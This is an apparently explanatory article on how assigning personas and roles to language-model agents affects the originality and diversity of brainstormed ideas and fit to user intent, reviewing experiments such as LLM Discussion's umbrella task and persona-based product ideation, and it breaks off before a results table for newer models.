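# Role-play by language-model agents: effects on creativity and on fidelity to the user's intent

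## What role-play by language-model agents is and how its results are measured

In role-play, a language-model agent acts out an identity or a job while it works on a task. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text piece by piece using patterns learned from their training text. An agent is a language model that runs with its own instructions, its own conversation history and sometimes tools such as web search. Developers assign agents roles such as futurist, junior researcher or customer, mainly hoping for more varied ideas or for results closer to what the user wants. Some systems use one character, while others put several into a discussion.

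### One request, three set-ups

In *LLM Discussion*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) published the prompts they gave to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, for tasks such as suggesting creative uses for an umbrella.

In the simplest set-up, one model receives only the task. The prompt contains a question about creative uses for an umbrella, an explanation of "creative" (clever, unusual, humorous and so on) and an instruction to list as many varied uses as possible.

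Assigning a persona means adding a paragraph before the task text, which stays the same. The Environmentalist prompt opens by stating that the model is an Environmentalist with a specialty in sustainability, whose "mission is to champion eco-friendly solutions".

The third set-up is a discussion among four GPT-3.5 agents. One has the Environmentalist persona, one has the Creative Professional persona, and two have the Futurist persona. In the first round, each agent receives its persona, an instruction to announce its role, the task, and a notice that it is in a group discussion with teammates. From the second round on, a program pastes the other three agents' latest lists in front of the task, so each agent has about thirty umbrella ideas in its prompt before it writes ten more. The agents have no other contact. The fifth and last round adds an instruction to finalize the list.

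A persona is a described identity (occupation, background, traits or views) that a prompt tells a model to adopt. A role is the function an agent has in a group or task, such as critic, facilitator or customer, with or without a persona. Orchestration is the set of rules or the controlling program that chooses the agents, orders their turns and combines their output. In the umbrella discussion, the developers wrote those rules in advance. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, call a system built this way a workflow, and contrast it with systems in which the models direct their own steps and use of tools.

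Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, sort personas by level of detail, from coarse to fine. A coarse persona can be as little as the label "marketing strategist", while a fine one may include degrees, a career history and personality traits. They say that coarse personas leave room for variety but can yield shallow or inconsistent contributions. Fine personas, by their account, make behaviour more predictable but less flexible, and are more likely to reinforce bias.

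### Why a persona changes the output

The Environmentalist paragraph contains no information about umbrellas. It has an effect because a language model's output depends on all the text in front of it. Franceschelli and Musolesi write the probability of an output $x$ given a prompt $z$ as

$$p(x \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

where $x_t$ is the token (a word or part of a word) at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far. A change to $z$ can change every factor in the product, although the model's parameters, and with them whatever it knows, stay as training left them. With the Environmentalist paragraph in $z$, a continuation about wildlife or recycling becomes more likely.

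*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes role-play prompting as selecting from the vast range of characters a model can already imitate. The prompt makes the model favour those that suit the task. A persona may therefore bring up knowledge that a plain prompt would leave unused, but a "doctor" prompt cannot supply medical knowledge that the model never learned. New information has to come from a document, a search tool or the user.

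The idea goes back at least to Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they treat all dialogue with a model as role-play, including ordinary assistance. On their account, a hidden preamble describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script as such a character plausibly would. They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model that agrees to think of an object only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, without settling on an object. If the player regenerates the final reveal, a different object may appear. A persona is not fixed in advance either. A few lines in the prompt start it off, and the conversation then extends or overwrites them.

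Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) updated this account in *The Persona Selection Model* to cover assistants that have gone through further training. They think this training refines one character, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with that character, but they are unsure how completely this explains models' behavior. If they are roughly right, a model given a Futurist prompt already has a strong default character.

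### Why copies of one model think alike

Four copies of GPT-3.5 with the same prompt choose words with the same probabilities, so their lists differ only by chance. Tuning narrows the range of answers further by rewarding conventional ones. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually tune it on human judgments about which of two answers is better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews research which found that annotators tend to favour answers that the untuned model was already likely to give, even when both answers are equally correct.

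*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) identifies another cause in the tuning formula, which makes majority-preferred answers far more common than their share of support. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the untuned model produces both equally often. In the standard formula, the tuned model's odds of A over B are $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for differing from the untuned model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so of the two answers the tuned model produces A about 98% of the time.

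Recurring character names are a familiar sign of repetition in machine-written fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Elara for Google's Gemma models and Elias for some others. Using several different models does not necessarily help. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports both repetition within a single model and similarity across models.

Researchers disagree about how severe the sameness of model outputs is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the set also contained about three dozen other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. This matters for role-play because if rare ideas already appear under a plain prompt, a different prompt may make them more common.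 Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting raised measured diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that some models are more varied than the human texts they should match, so the tendency toward sameness is not universal.

### Human precursors

As a remedy for sameness, Lu and colleagues borrowed rolestorming, or brainstorming in character, from human groups. Lucidspark's *How to use the rolestorming brainstorming method*, a software vendor's guide, credits the technique to Rick Griggs, a productivity and training manager in the 1980s, and says it became popular after Arthur VanGundy described it in a 2004 book of creativity exercises. Participants first offer the obvious ideas as themselves. Then they pick a persona, consider how that person approaches problems, and offer ideas with a phrase such as "My character says".

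The guide lists three benefits for a group. Playing a character gives people some distance from their ideas, so they are more willing to say odd things. Taking another viewpoint pushes them past the obvious, and the fun of acting keeps them engaged. Only the benefit of a new viewpoint applies straightforwardly to a model, which does not get bored or embarrassed, though its trained tendency toward conventional answers is perhaps a rough analogue of embarrassment.

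Design thinking, a method of developing products around users' needs, also uses role-play to generate ideas. Participants often play a millionaire because the part frees them from thinking about budgets. Edward de Bono's Six Thinking Hats instead divides the work by kind of thinking: white for facts, red for feelings, black for risks, yellow for benefits, green for new ideas and blue for running the process. Lu and colleagues wrote prompts of both kinds, including hats that are roles with hardly any persona and a Visionary Millionaire that is nearly all persona.

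### Measuring creativity

Most researchers count an idea as creative only if it is both novel and useful. Franceschelli and Musolesi take this criterion from Runco and Jaeger's standard definition, which requires originality and effectiveness. An umbrella made of soup isn't creative because it isn't useful, and using an umbrella as a walking stick isn't creative because it isn't novel.

Diversity is a separate measure because it describes a set of ideas rather than any single idea. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test that asks for ten nouns as unlike one another as possible. GPT-5.4 had the top score, and the nouns within each of its answers varied widely, but 39 of its 40 answers included "quasar".

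The umbrella request is an item from the Alternative Uses Test, which *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) traces to the psychologist J. P. Guilford in 1967. People list as many uses as they can for a common object within a time limit. Scorers often look at the number of relevant answers (fluency), the number of categories (flexibility), their rarity (originality) and their detail (elaboration). Fluency means little for a model, which can list uses indefinitely. More seriously, Schapiro and colleagues point out that test material has leaked into training data, so a model's clever answer may be copied from that data. They also note that, even among people, test scores correlate with self-reported creative achievement at only about 0.2. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) cautions that strong results on general tests may not carry over to a brief for a particular brand.

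People or a model must then score the answers. In blind human rating, people score ideas without knowing who or what produced them, so their opinion of AI doesn't affect the result, but they can still favor long answers. In the ratings that Lu and colleagues collected, human scores for elaboration correlated with length at 0.83, while a model's scores correlated at 0.43. One answer to how a donkey and a horse are alike was that both might accompany humans into space. Ten people gave it an average of 3.88 out of 5 for elaboration, and the model gave it 1. A persona that only makes an agent wordier could therefore appear to improve its answers.

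A model judge is a language model that scores outputs in place of human raters. Lu and colleagues had theirs score ideas from 1 (mundane) to 5 (extraordinarily rare). Automated scoring is cheap and can agree closely with human ratings. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 with human raters for one such scorer, OCSAI. But model judges have known biases toward answers of a certain length or position. Using the same model to write and score ideas, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, is also a problem because its scores for originality then depend on the same training that produced the ideas.

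Embedding similarity does without a judge. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Automated scoring of the Alternative Uses Test, as *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) describes it, measures the distance between a proposed use and the object. For the diversity of $n$ ideas with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, researchers can average the distance over all pairs:

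$$D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr)$$

Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, against roughly 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas passed the 0.8 threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had used as a sign of convergence. Personas can also cause the opposite error, since an Environmentalist and a Futurist may describe the same hanging plant holder in such different words that it counts as two ideas. Other measures count the categories that ideas fall into or, like the Vendi Score, estimate how many effectively distinct items a set contains.

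### Fidelity to the user's intent

Whether an idea is useful depends on who it is for. User intent is what the person wants from the output: the explicit request, its purpose and the person's taste, any of which may change during the work. For example, the umbrella request might come from a volunteer at a repair workshop who has a box of broken umbrellas and ten children arriving on Saturday.

An answer obeys her request if it lists creative uses for umbrellas. The virtual-reality umbrella that a Futurist agent proposed in Lu and colleagues' study would obey the request, but it would not serve her purpose because the children cannot build it from scrap. Umbrella kites would serve her purpose well, but she may still reject them as a matter of taste because she wants the afternoon to feel like engineering rather than crafts.

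A model judge, or a stranger with a checklist, can verify the first kind of fit. Assessing the second requires knowing about the box and the children, or trying the idea out. Only the volunteer can judge the third, and she may not know what she wants until she has seen a few options. The system's design affects how often she can say what she wants. Lin and colleagues place systems on a scale by how much the agents start and judge the work themselves, and they warn that too much initiative can reduce the user's trust. Agents that set their own sub-goals also give her fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding.

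### Two hopes and the doubt about each

If different prompts make different continuations more likely, several well-chosen personas should produce ideas that one plain prompt rarely does, and a discussion should let the agents combine them. But the personas may change only the vocabulary. They all run on the same model, and a model may also have come up with the personas. Lu and colleagues, for example, got theirs by asking GPT-4 which ones people typically use to boost creative thinking. Discussions also use far more text and computing than a single answer, so a fair comparison has to give the plain prompt as many attempts as the personas get.

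Role-play might help an answer fit the user's intent more closely. An agent playing the customer might raise needs that the user forgot to mention, and an expert persona might bring in the standards of a trade. But the model guesses what the customer is like from its training text and a line or two of description, and the actual user may want something untypical. A persona is also one more instruction for the model to follow. The Environmentalist's mission is added to the volunteer's request, and where the two conflict, the model may follow the mission.

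## Agents with assigned roles discuss creative tasks: the LLM Discussion experiment

The umbrella discussion comes from an early test of whether role-play makes a model's ideas more original. Lu and colleagues saw two obstacles to originality. Chat models have little training in talking to one another, so their discussions converge quickly, and copies of one model produce similar ideas. In LLM Debate, an existing method, agents read each other's answers over several rounds, but each keeps its own answer and checks the others for mistakes, which suits arithmetic better than brainstorming. Lu and colleagues wanted agents to build on each other's ideas, and they added personas so that the ideas would differ from the start.

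### Personas and phases

GPT-4 generated ten personas, including a Startup Founder, a Digital Nomad, an Industry Insider and a Customer, each with a speciality and a short description. Lu and colleagues call the set a first attempt. The personas resemble the participants in a business workshop, which is roughly what a request for typical roles should produce.

Lu and colleagues call round one the initiation phase, rounds two to four the discussion phase and round five the convergence phase. The convergence phase ends with four separate lists rather than a single shared one.

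Lu and colleagues chose four agents and five rounds after trying other numbers on the Alternative Uses Test. More rounds raised originality but lowered elaboration. They tuned these settings on the same test that gave their best-known result, so that result probably overstates the method's benefit slightly. They also used three other tests: Instances (for example, name things that are round), Similarities (say how two things are alike) and a scientific creativity test with tasks such as improving a bicycle.

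### The umbrella task from first round to last

The personas are easy to recognize in round one. The Environmentalist suggests a shelter for wildlife, while both Futurists propose solar-powered umbrellas, umbrella drones and virtual-reality umbrellas. Some answers already overlap, since the Environmentalist and the Creative Professional both suggest a chandelier and a hanging plant holder.

In round two the Environmentalist adds a birdhouse, a bike rack and wind chimes made from the spokes. In round three it turns a teammate's idea for a language-exchange event into a picnic, building on others' ideas as the researchers wanted. By then, though, the agents have largely moved from objects to events. Four of the Environmentalist's ten ideas (a scavenger hunt, a storytelling circle, a community art project and a wellness retreat) also appear under the same names on teammates' lists from that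 round. The agents did not copy these from each other, since they could not see each other's third lists while writing, but they share a model and had been reading much of the same text. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attributes a similar narrowing to shared training and a pull toward consensus.

Some agents do copy their teammates in the last round. The Environmentalist's final list is one teammate's fourth list, slightly shortened, with all ten ideas in the same order. One Futurist submits the Environmentalist's fourth list as its own. The Creative Professional picks ideas from several teammates. Only the second Futurist writes a mostly new list, which includes a night market under glowing umbrellas.

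Only one of the Environmentalist's ten final ideas, an upcycling workshop, has much to do with the environment. It would be little help to the volunteer with the box of broken umbrellas, since she is already running one. The umbrella kite, which would have suited her, was on the Environmentalist's first list but is on none of the four final lists. A single published log cannot show how often discussions go this way.

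### What the model judge and the human raters preferred

In addition to the model judge's scores, Lu and colleagues collected 1,406 responses from 42 human raters. The table gives the average originality scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Test | Scored by | Single agent | LLM Debate | LLM Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | Model judge | 3.47 | 3.73 | 4.44 |
| Alternative Uses | People | 2.50 | 3.80 | 3.84 |
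| Instances | Model judge | 2.46 | 2.61 | 3.65 |
| Instances | People | 1.67 | 1.25 | 3.46 |
| Similarities | Model judge | 2.66 | 2.81 | 3.29 |
| Similarities | People | 1.97 | 1.90 | 2.96 |
| Scientific | Model judge | 3.18 | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| Scientific | People | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

Both the model judge and the human raters scored the discussion well above the single agent on every test. They disagreed about its lead over debate, which is the more important comparison for role-play because the debating agents had no personas. On Alternative Uses, the model judge gave the discussion a lead of 0.71 points, but people gave it a lead of only 0.04, which is negligible because each method's scores had a standard deviation of about one point. On the scientific test, people rated debate very slightly higher. They rated the discussion clearly higher than debate only on Instances and Similarities.

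Human ratings also have a weakness, as the answer about donkeys and horses in space shows. The answer, titled "Interstellar Companions", imagines the animals helping people in "uncharted realms of the cosmos". It doesn't name anything that donkeys and horses have in common, and it would work just as well for dogs. Since the task asks for a similarity, the model judge's bottom score for elaboration seems more accurate than the high average from people.

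The answer is 32 words long, the average for discussion answers on the Similarities test, where single-agent answers averaged 13. On that test, people rated the discussion far above debate for elaboration (3.54 to 2.38), but the model judge put debate slightly ahead (2.61 to 2.52). People therefore probably rated the discussion highly in part because its answers were long. Length seems to explain less of the discussion's advantage in the model judge's originality scores. Those scores correlated only weakly with length, and the discussion still did better on most tests when Lu and colleagues compared answers of similar length.

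### Separating the personas from the discussion

Lu and colleagues ran an ablation, which means removing one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. One version had personas but no phase prompts, and the other had phase prompts but no personas. Each version scored higher for originality than both the single agent and LLM Debate on all four tests, based on the model judge's ratings.

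Combining personas with the discussion phases did not reliably improve scores further. Across four tests, each scored for originality and elaboration, the full method had the best score in four of eight cases, three of them for originality. On Alternative Uses, the test with the highest scores, personas alone did better than the full method on both originality (4.58 to 4.44) and elaboration (4.46 to 4.22), so the phases seem to have lowered scores slightly on that test.

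Comparing the full method with the persona-free discussion gives the fairest estimate of what the personas add, since both involve several agents reading and rewriting. With personas, originality was higher by 0.49 on Alternative Uses, 0.37 on Instances, 0.25 on Similarities and 0.23 on the scientific test. This is the study's best evidence for role-play, but it rests entirely on GPT-3.5 scoring its own output, and the model may simply give higher originality scores to a Futurist's vocabulary.

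A persona helped much less when an agent worked alone. Lu and colleagues tried each of the ten personas and six thinking hats on a single agent, apparently on Alternative Uses. Originality averaged 3.62, compared with 3.47 with no persona. The Futurist scored highest, at 3.86, while the Environmentalist scored 3.50, barely above the baseline. Elaboration rose more than originality, from 3.08 to an average of about 3.76, so giving a single agent a persona mostly made its ideas more detailed.

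Newer models may gain even less from personas. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had people rate ideas from teams of GPT-4.1 agents. Teams with different personas scored 0.267 for creativity, and teams without personas scored 0.269.

### Twenty calls against one

Four agents writing in each of five rounds make twenty calls to the model, while the single agent makes one. The amount of text grows by more than a factor of twenty because every agent also rereads its teammates' lists. *BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares several authors with LLM Discussion, measured the difference with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A discussion used about 89,000 input tokens and about 13,000 output tokens per question, while a plain prompt used 22 and about 400. The discussion cost roughly a hundred times as much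 and took eight and a half minutes instead of 24 seconds.

The single prompt is a reasonable baseline for deciding whether a discussion is worth the trouble, but a poor one for explaining why the discussion scored higher. The discussion's twenty calls allow a lot of revising and discarding, with or without personas. Sampling twenty plain lists would not alone raise the average score, but choosing the best ideas from them could. Brainstorm, then Select, a method in which one model generates ideas and then filters them, scored 3.84 for originality on Alternative Uses, well above the plain prompt's 3.47. A stronger baseline would have one plain agent write and revise twenty lists and then keep its ten best ideas.

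Pai and colleagues compared LLM Discussion with a single prompt that tells one model to answer from several professional perspectives. They measured originality on the same four tests, using two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each method produced more original answers in four of the eight comparisons, and the single prompt cost about a forty-fifth as much. A third model, Gemma-3-4B, became unstable as the discussion grew longer. Eleven volunteers also rated a small sample of answers. They found the discussion's answers more original than a plain prompt's on three tests but less elaborate on three, whereas Lu and colleagues' raters had found the discussion's answers more elaborate on all four.

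These results call for some caution because the models were small and Pai and colleagues were promoting a competing method of their own. Their method, which adds numerical representations of several personas directly to a model's internal state, had the highest originality scores in nearly every test. But other work also suggests that a single model can do much of what a group does. *Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested brainwriting, in which participants write ideas and build on each other's. Model judges rated the ideas from four separate agents as the most original, but one model simulating all the roles achieved roughly 70% of the gain, and usefulness did not differ significantly.

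*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, with equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat five kinds of multi-agent system in most conditions on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Brainstorming may be different because it has no single right answer, but the result is a good reason to match token budgets before crediting the personas.

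### Persona pairs, apart and together

Lu and colleagues drew all their personas from one list. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (2025), Straub, Khan and colleagues at Meta's Reality Labs studied which personas to combine. They asked pairs of GPT-4.1 agents how new technology could improve the training of medical professionals. They paired a Doctor with a VR (virtual reality) Engineer, a Dentist with an iOS Engineer, and a Doctor with a Nurse. Two generalists without a profession were the control.

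Each pair worked in three modes. In the separate mode, each agent wrote fifteen ideas and saw only its own earlier ones. In the together mode, the agents took turns and saw all of both agents' earlier ideas. In the third mode, each agent wrote five ideas alone and then ten in conversation.

To see whether the personas led to different ideas, Straub and colleagues used an algorithm to group the ideas by meaning, without information about who wrote them. They calculated cluster purity, the share of ideas that fall in a group where their own author contributed the most ideas. When two agents contribute equally, purity cannot go below 0.5. In the separate mode, the Dentist and iOS Engineer scored 0.80 and the Doctor and VR Engineer 0.74, while the generalists scored 0.53 and the Doctor and Nurse 0.50. Conversation made the ideas within each of the first two pairs more similar, lowering their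 purity to between 0.67 and 0.71.

Purity measures how far apart two agents are, which is different from how much ground they cover. For coverage, Straub and colleagues sorted ideas into themes such as haptics or telemedicine and calculated the entropy of each agent's list,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the agent's ideas in theme $k$. Entropy is higher when ideas spread evenly over many themes. Every generalist list scored higher (2.73 to 3.18) than every list by the Doctor or the VR Engineer (2.33 to 2.62).

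Part of the gap is artificial, because the generalists' ideas were sorted into ten themes and the other pair's into eight, which lowers the second pair's maximum score. But the generalists still score higher when each pair's ideas are pooled. In the separate mode, the published counts give about 3.15 for the two generalists and 2.75 for the Doctor and VR Engineer. The professional personas led each agent to concentrate on its own area, so the pair covered fewer themes. Straub and colleagues see this as focus and describe the generalists as broad but shallow. That may be right, though focus is a different benefit from the variety developers usually hope for.

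The evidence that the focused ideas were also better is weak. Straub and colleagues had GPT-5 grade novelty and depth while playing a Generalist, a UX Researcher, a Doctor and a VR Engineer. The Doctor and VR Engineer pair scored highest, especially when the agents worked apart first. However, two of the graders had the same professions as the agents they were grading, and the instructions listed "cross-domain" ideas among those that deserve a high novelty score, which favored a pair from two domains. The study also used one question, about thirty ideas per condition and no human raters. The study does show that the choice of personas changes the subject matter of the ideas. The researchers found similar themes when they repeated the task with models from Meta, Anthropic and Google.

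### A roundtable with private thoughts and a facilitator

In *The Virtual Roundtable*, also from Reality Labs, Dorn, Khan and Mumford (2026) put thirteen personas in one conversation and added an agent to run it. The personas were mostly types of consumer, such as a Busy Working Parent, a Foodie and a Retired Empty Nester, each with a character sketch of 60 to 80 words. They discussed how AI smart glasses could make life easier and more productive.

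One agent speaks at a time. After each public comment, the other twelve each write a private thought and rate how eager they are to speak. The facilitator can name the next speaker. If it doesn't, a very eager agent may interrupt, or the next speaker is chosen by a weighted draw. The facilitator offers no ideas and usually stays silent, but it tracks who has spoken and can send an agent private guidance if the group is becoming lopsided or too agreeable.

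The agents first discuss the topic without proposing anything. Then each may submit two ideas, and finally each gets five votes for other agents' ideas. These quotas prevent one talkative agent from dominating. If a new idea is too similar to an earlier one, the program counts it as a vote for the earlier idea.

In the published session, the winning idea was a privacy mode that processes everything on the glasses. The Tech Enthusiast had first planned to save battery life by sending some of the work to remote servers. It said it changed the plan after the Homebody, the Retired Empty Nester and the Travel Enthusiast objected that privacy and offline use were not negotiable. The objections seem to have persuaded it, but its explanation is also generated text. Confirming this would require rerunning the session without the objections to see whether the same idea still appeared.

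Dorn and colleagues then ran 34 sessions that differed only in the length of the opening discussion, from 0 to 25 minutes. They measured influence by tracing the earlier comments and thoughts each agent cited. The longest chain of citations behind an idea grew from an average of 10.8 steps to 70.7, and the share of the discussion that fed into an average idea rose from 0% to 83%. Some of this increase was inevitable, since agents had no discussion to cite in the sessions without one and more to cite in the longer ones.

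Dorn and colleagues measured the diversity of the ideas by average embedding distance, which hardly changed ($r = 0.16$, not statistically significant). They conclude that the choice of personas limits how varied the ideas can be, while discussion deepens them. The claim about personas is plausible but untested, because all 34 sessions used the same thirteen personas and none ran without them. The duplicate filter also kept near-copies off the board in every session, so it could have hidden a narrowing of ideas like the one in the umbrella log.

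As for depth, a long chain of citations does not necessarily lead to a good idea, and no person or model judge rated the results. The personas' own vote was the only assessment of quality. It reflects what a language model expects a working parent or a retired person to want from smart glasses. Dorn and colleagues would have to ask such people to find out whether they would really put privacy ahead of battery life.

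## Ordinary people and famous founders as personas in a product-idea experiment

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared different kinds of persona with one another and with no persona, whereas Dorn and colleagues never varied their personas. The main tests used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each session independently produced ten ideas for fitness products, so discussion between agents could not affect the results.

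### Why separate sessions produce similar ideas

When many people ask a chat model for ten product ideas, they get much the same products, though any one list can look inventive. This may not bother a single user, but it matters to firms that want to stand out and to customers who want a choice. Deng and colleagues attribute the sameness to two mechanisms, both familiar from research on human creativity.

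The first is a lack of knowledge partitioning. Each person has a small, distinctive part of human knowledge. A birdwatcher inventing a fitness product might think of a hiking app that plans routes around seasonal migration, while a software engineer might turn workouts into a game. A language model has learned from the writing of both, but training merges their knowledge into one distribution, and every new session draws its first idea from that distribution. A hundred sessions are therefore more like one person answering a hundred times, with no memory of the earlier answers, than like a hundred people answering once each.

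The second mechanism is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones. Product developers who have just seen examples of existing products tend to come up with fewer ideas, and less novel ones. Similarly, after a model proposes a smart device that tracks progress, its next idea is more likely to involve sensors and tracking.

Deng and colleagues call a persona a sampling cue, meaning words that steer the model toward a particular region of what it already knows. On this account, a persona changes where a session starts but doesn't give the model any new ability. Telling a model to be Elon Musk doesn't make it more inventive, whether or not Musk himself is inventive. The persona is useful if it leads to ideas that other sessions don't reach.

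This goes against earlier advice to use famous innovators as personas. Writers often mention these people together and in similar contexts, so their names should lead a model to similar ideas. Randomly chosen people should produce more varied ideas across sessions. The account also predicts that a persona will make fixation worse, because it stays in the prompt for the whole session.

### Ninety-nine people and three sets of sessions

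Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, because they might have been consulting a chatbot. The remaining 99 each submitted ten ideas, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 sessions per condition, with the session's earlier ideas in its context.

In one condition the model had no persona. In another, it had the persona of a different fitness entrepreneur in each session, such as Chip Wilson, the founder of the clothing company Lululemon. The researchers used ChatGPT to compile the list of entrepreneurs. For the third condition, they drew 99 personas at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented identities. The 99 included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, a dairy farmer who hosts farm tours and an award-winning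 ink chemist. "Ordinary" here means randomly chosen, and a few of these people are eminent.

Nearly all the founders work in or near the fitness business, and three of them come from a single company, the workout app Sweat. Few of the ordinary personas have anything to do with exercise. The experiment therefore compares fitness insiders with outsiders as much as it compares famous people with unknown ones. A list of 99 famous chefs, architects and novelists might have done just as well as the ordinary personas.

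### Counting different ideas

Embedding similarity is sensitive to wording, and people vary their phrasing more than a model does, so embeddings can exaggerate the difference between people and models. Two people suggested eating more fruit, but one of them listed apples, oranges, bananas and cherries, and their ideas had a similarity of only 0.37. Two of the model's ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app.

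Deng and colleagues instead had GPT-4o sort each idea by fitness goal (9 categories), psychological need (9) and product form (10). They illustrate their three measures with two ideas:

| | Fitness goal | Psychological need | Product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | Cardio & Endurance | Progress & Mastery | Subscription / Coaching |
| Second idea | Strength & Muscle | Progress & Mastery | Smart Equipment |

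The first measure counts the categories that appear anywhere in the set. These two ideas cover two goals, one need and two forms, for a total of five out of a possible 28. The second counts unique combinations of goal, need and form. The two ideas have different combinations, so the count is two out of a possible $9 \times 9 \times 10 = 810$. The third is the average number of dimensions on which a pair of ideas differs. This pair differs in goal and form, so its distance is 2 out of 3. In large sets, nearly all 28 categories appear, so the count of combinations is the most informative measure.

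The worry about embeddings was partly justified. Deng and colleagues applied two published embedding measures to the same ideas, and only one exaggerated the gap between people and the default model. The gap was 16.4 standard deviations on that measure and 4.6 on the other, compared with 5.0 to 6.8 on the category measures.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, checked for the same problem by having a model rewrite ideas from students and GPT-4 in a uniform style. Between 80% and 90% of the embedding gap remained, so most of it probably reflects real differences in subject matter.

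### Where sessions start and how far they range

The table gives the main results for GPT-4o. The second and third rows are averages over many random groups of ten participants or sessions.

| | People | No persona | Founders | Ordinary personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique combinations, all 990 ideas | 208 | 89 | 164 | 208 |
| Unique combinations, ten participants | 59.2 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
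| Categories in ten first ideas | 14.3 | 8.7 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Categories gained per idea | 1.020 | 1.023 | 0.985 | 0.875 |

Ordinary personas more than doubled the model's number of combinations to 208, the same number as people produced. The tie slightly overstates the model's performance, because people were still a little ahead in groups of ten. Founder personas also helped, but less. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, had very little effect. An increase from 1.0 to 1.5 raised the count from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 the output was often garbled.

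Fixation on earlier ideas can't affect a first idea, so first ideas show the effect of partitioning alone. The default model's first ideas covered far fewer categories than people's. Ordinary personas closed almost all of this gap, and founder personas closed about two-thirds.

To measure fixation, Deng and colleagues counted how many categories each session had covered after one idea, two ideas and so on, and fitted a straight line to the counts. The slope is the number of new categories per idea and cannot exceed three. It was about one for both people and the default model, so a single default session covers about as many categories as a single person. The model covers less than people do overall because its sessions repeat the same categories.

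Ordinary personas reduced the slope, as the account predicts, but founders had no significant effect on it. The benefit of personas therefore depends on pooling many sessions, each with a different persona. A user who picks one persona and asks for ten ideas will probably get a slightly narrower list than a plain prompt would give. Straub and colleagues similarly found that their professional personas covered fewer themes than the generalists. A narrower list can still be useful, for example to someone designing a product for dairy farmers who wants all ten ideas to suit them.

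### Adding chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model work through written steps before giving its final answer. In their second study, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then write each idea as a sentence. They expected this to reduce fixation because short titles leave less text that could influence later ideas, and because the model is explicitly told to make the titles different. A new group of people followed a similar procedure, and 83 of them completed it properly, so the comparisons use 83 participants or sessions per condition.

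Without personas, chain-of-thought prompting raised the number of unique combinations from 85 to 152. With ordinary personas, it raised the number from 190 to 240, 22% more than the 196 people produced under the original procedure. The slopes also rose, from 1.023 to 1.354 without personas and from 0.875 to 1.067 with them. First ideas became only slightly more diverse. The two techniques therefore seem to complement each other, with personas making the first ideas more varied and the revision step broadening the range of ideas in each list.

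The procedure did not help people. The number of combinations they produced fell slightly, from 196 to 184, and their slope barely changed. Deng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think about a white bear after someone has mentioned it. Paid participants may also put less effort into revising a list than a model does.

The model's gain may not come from chain-of-thought prompting alone, because with that prompting it wrote all ten ideas in one reply, whereas in the comparison sessions it wrote them one at a time. When the researchers added the revision step after the model had written its ideas one at a time, the number of combinations rose only from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them. The slope for the persona sessions did not rise significantly. Perhaps revising finished ideas comes too late, as the fixation account would suggest, or perhaps writing ten ideas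 in one reply increases variety even without revision. Testing a condition in which the model writes ten ideas at once without being told to revise them would help settle this.

### Results on newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated both studies with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same prompts and personas. The table shows the number of unique combinations in each full set of up to 990 ideas. The figure for people is 208.

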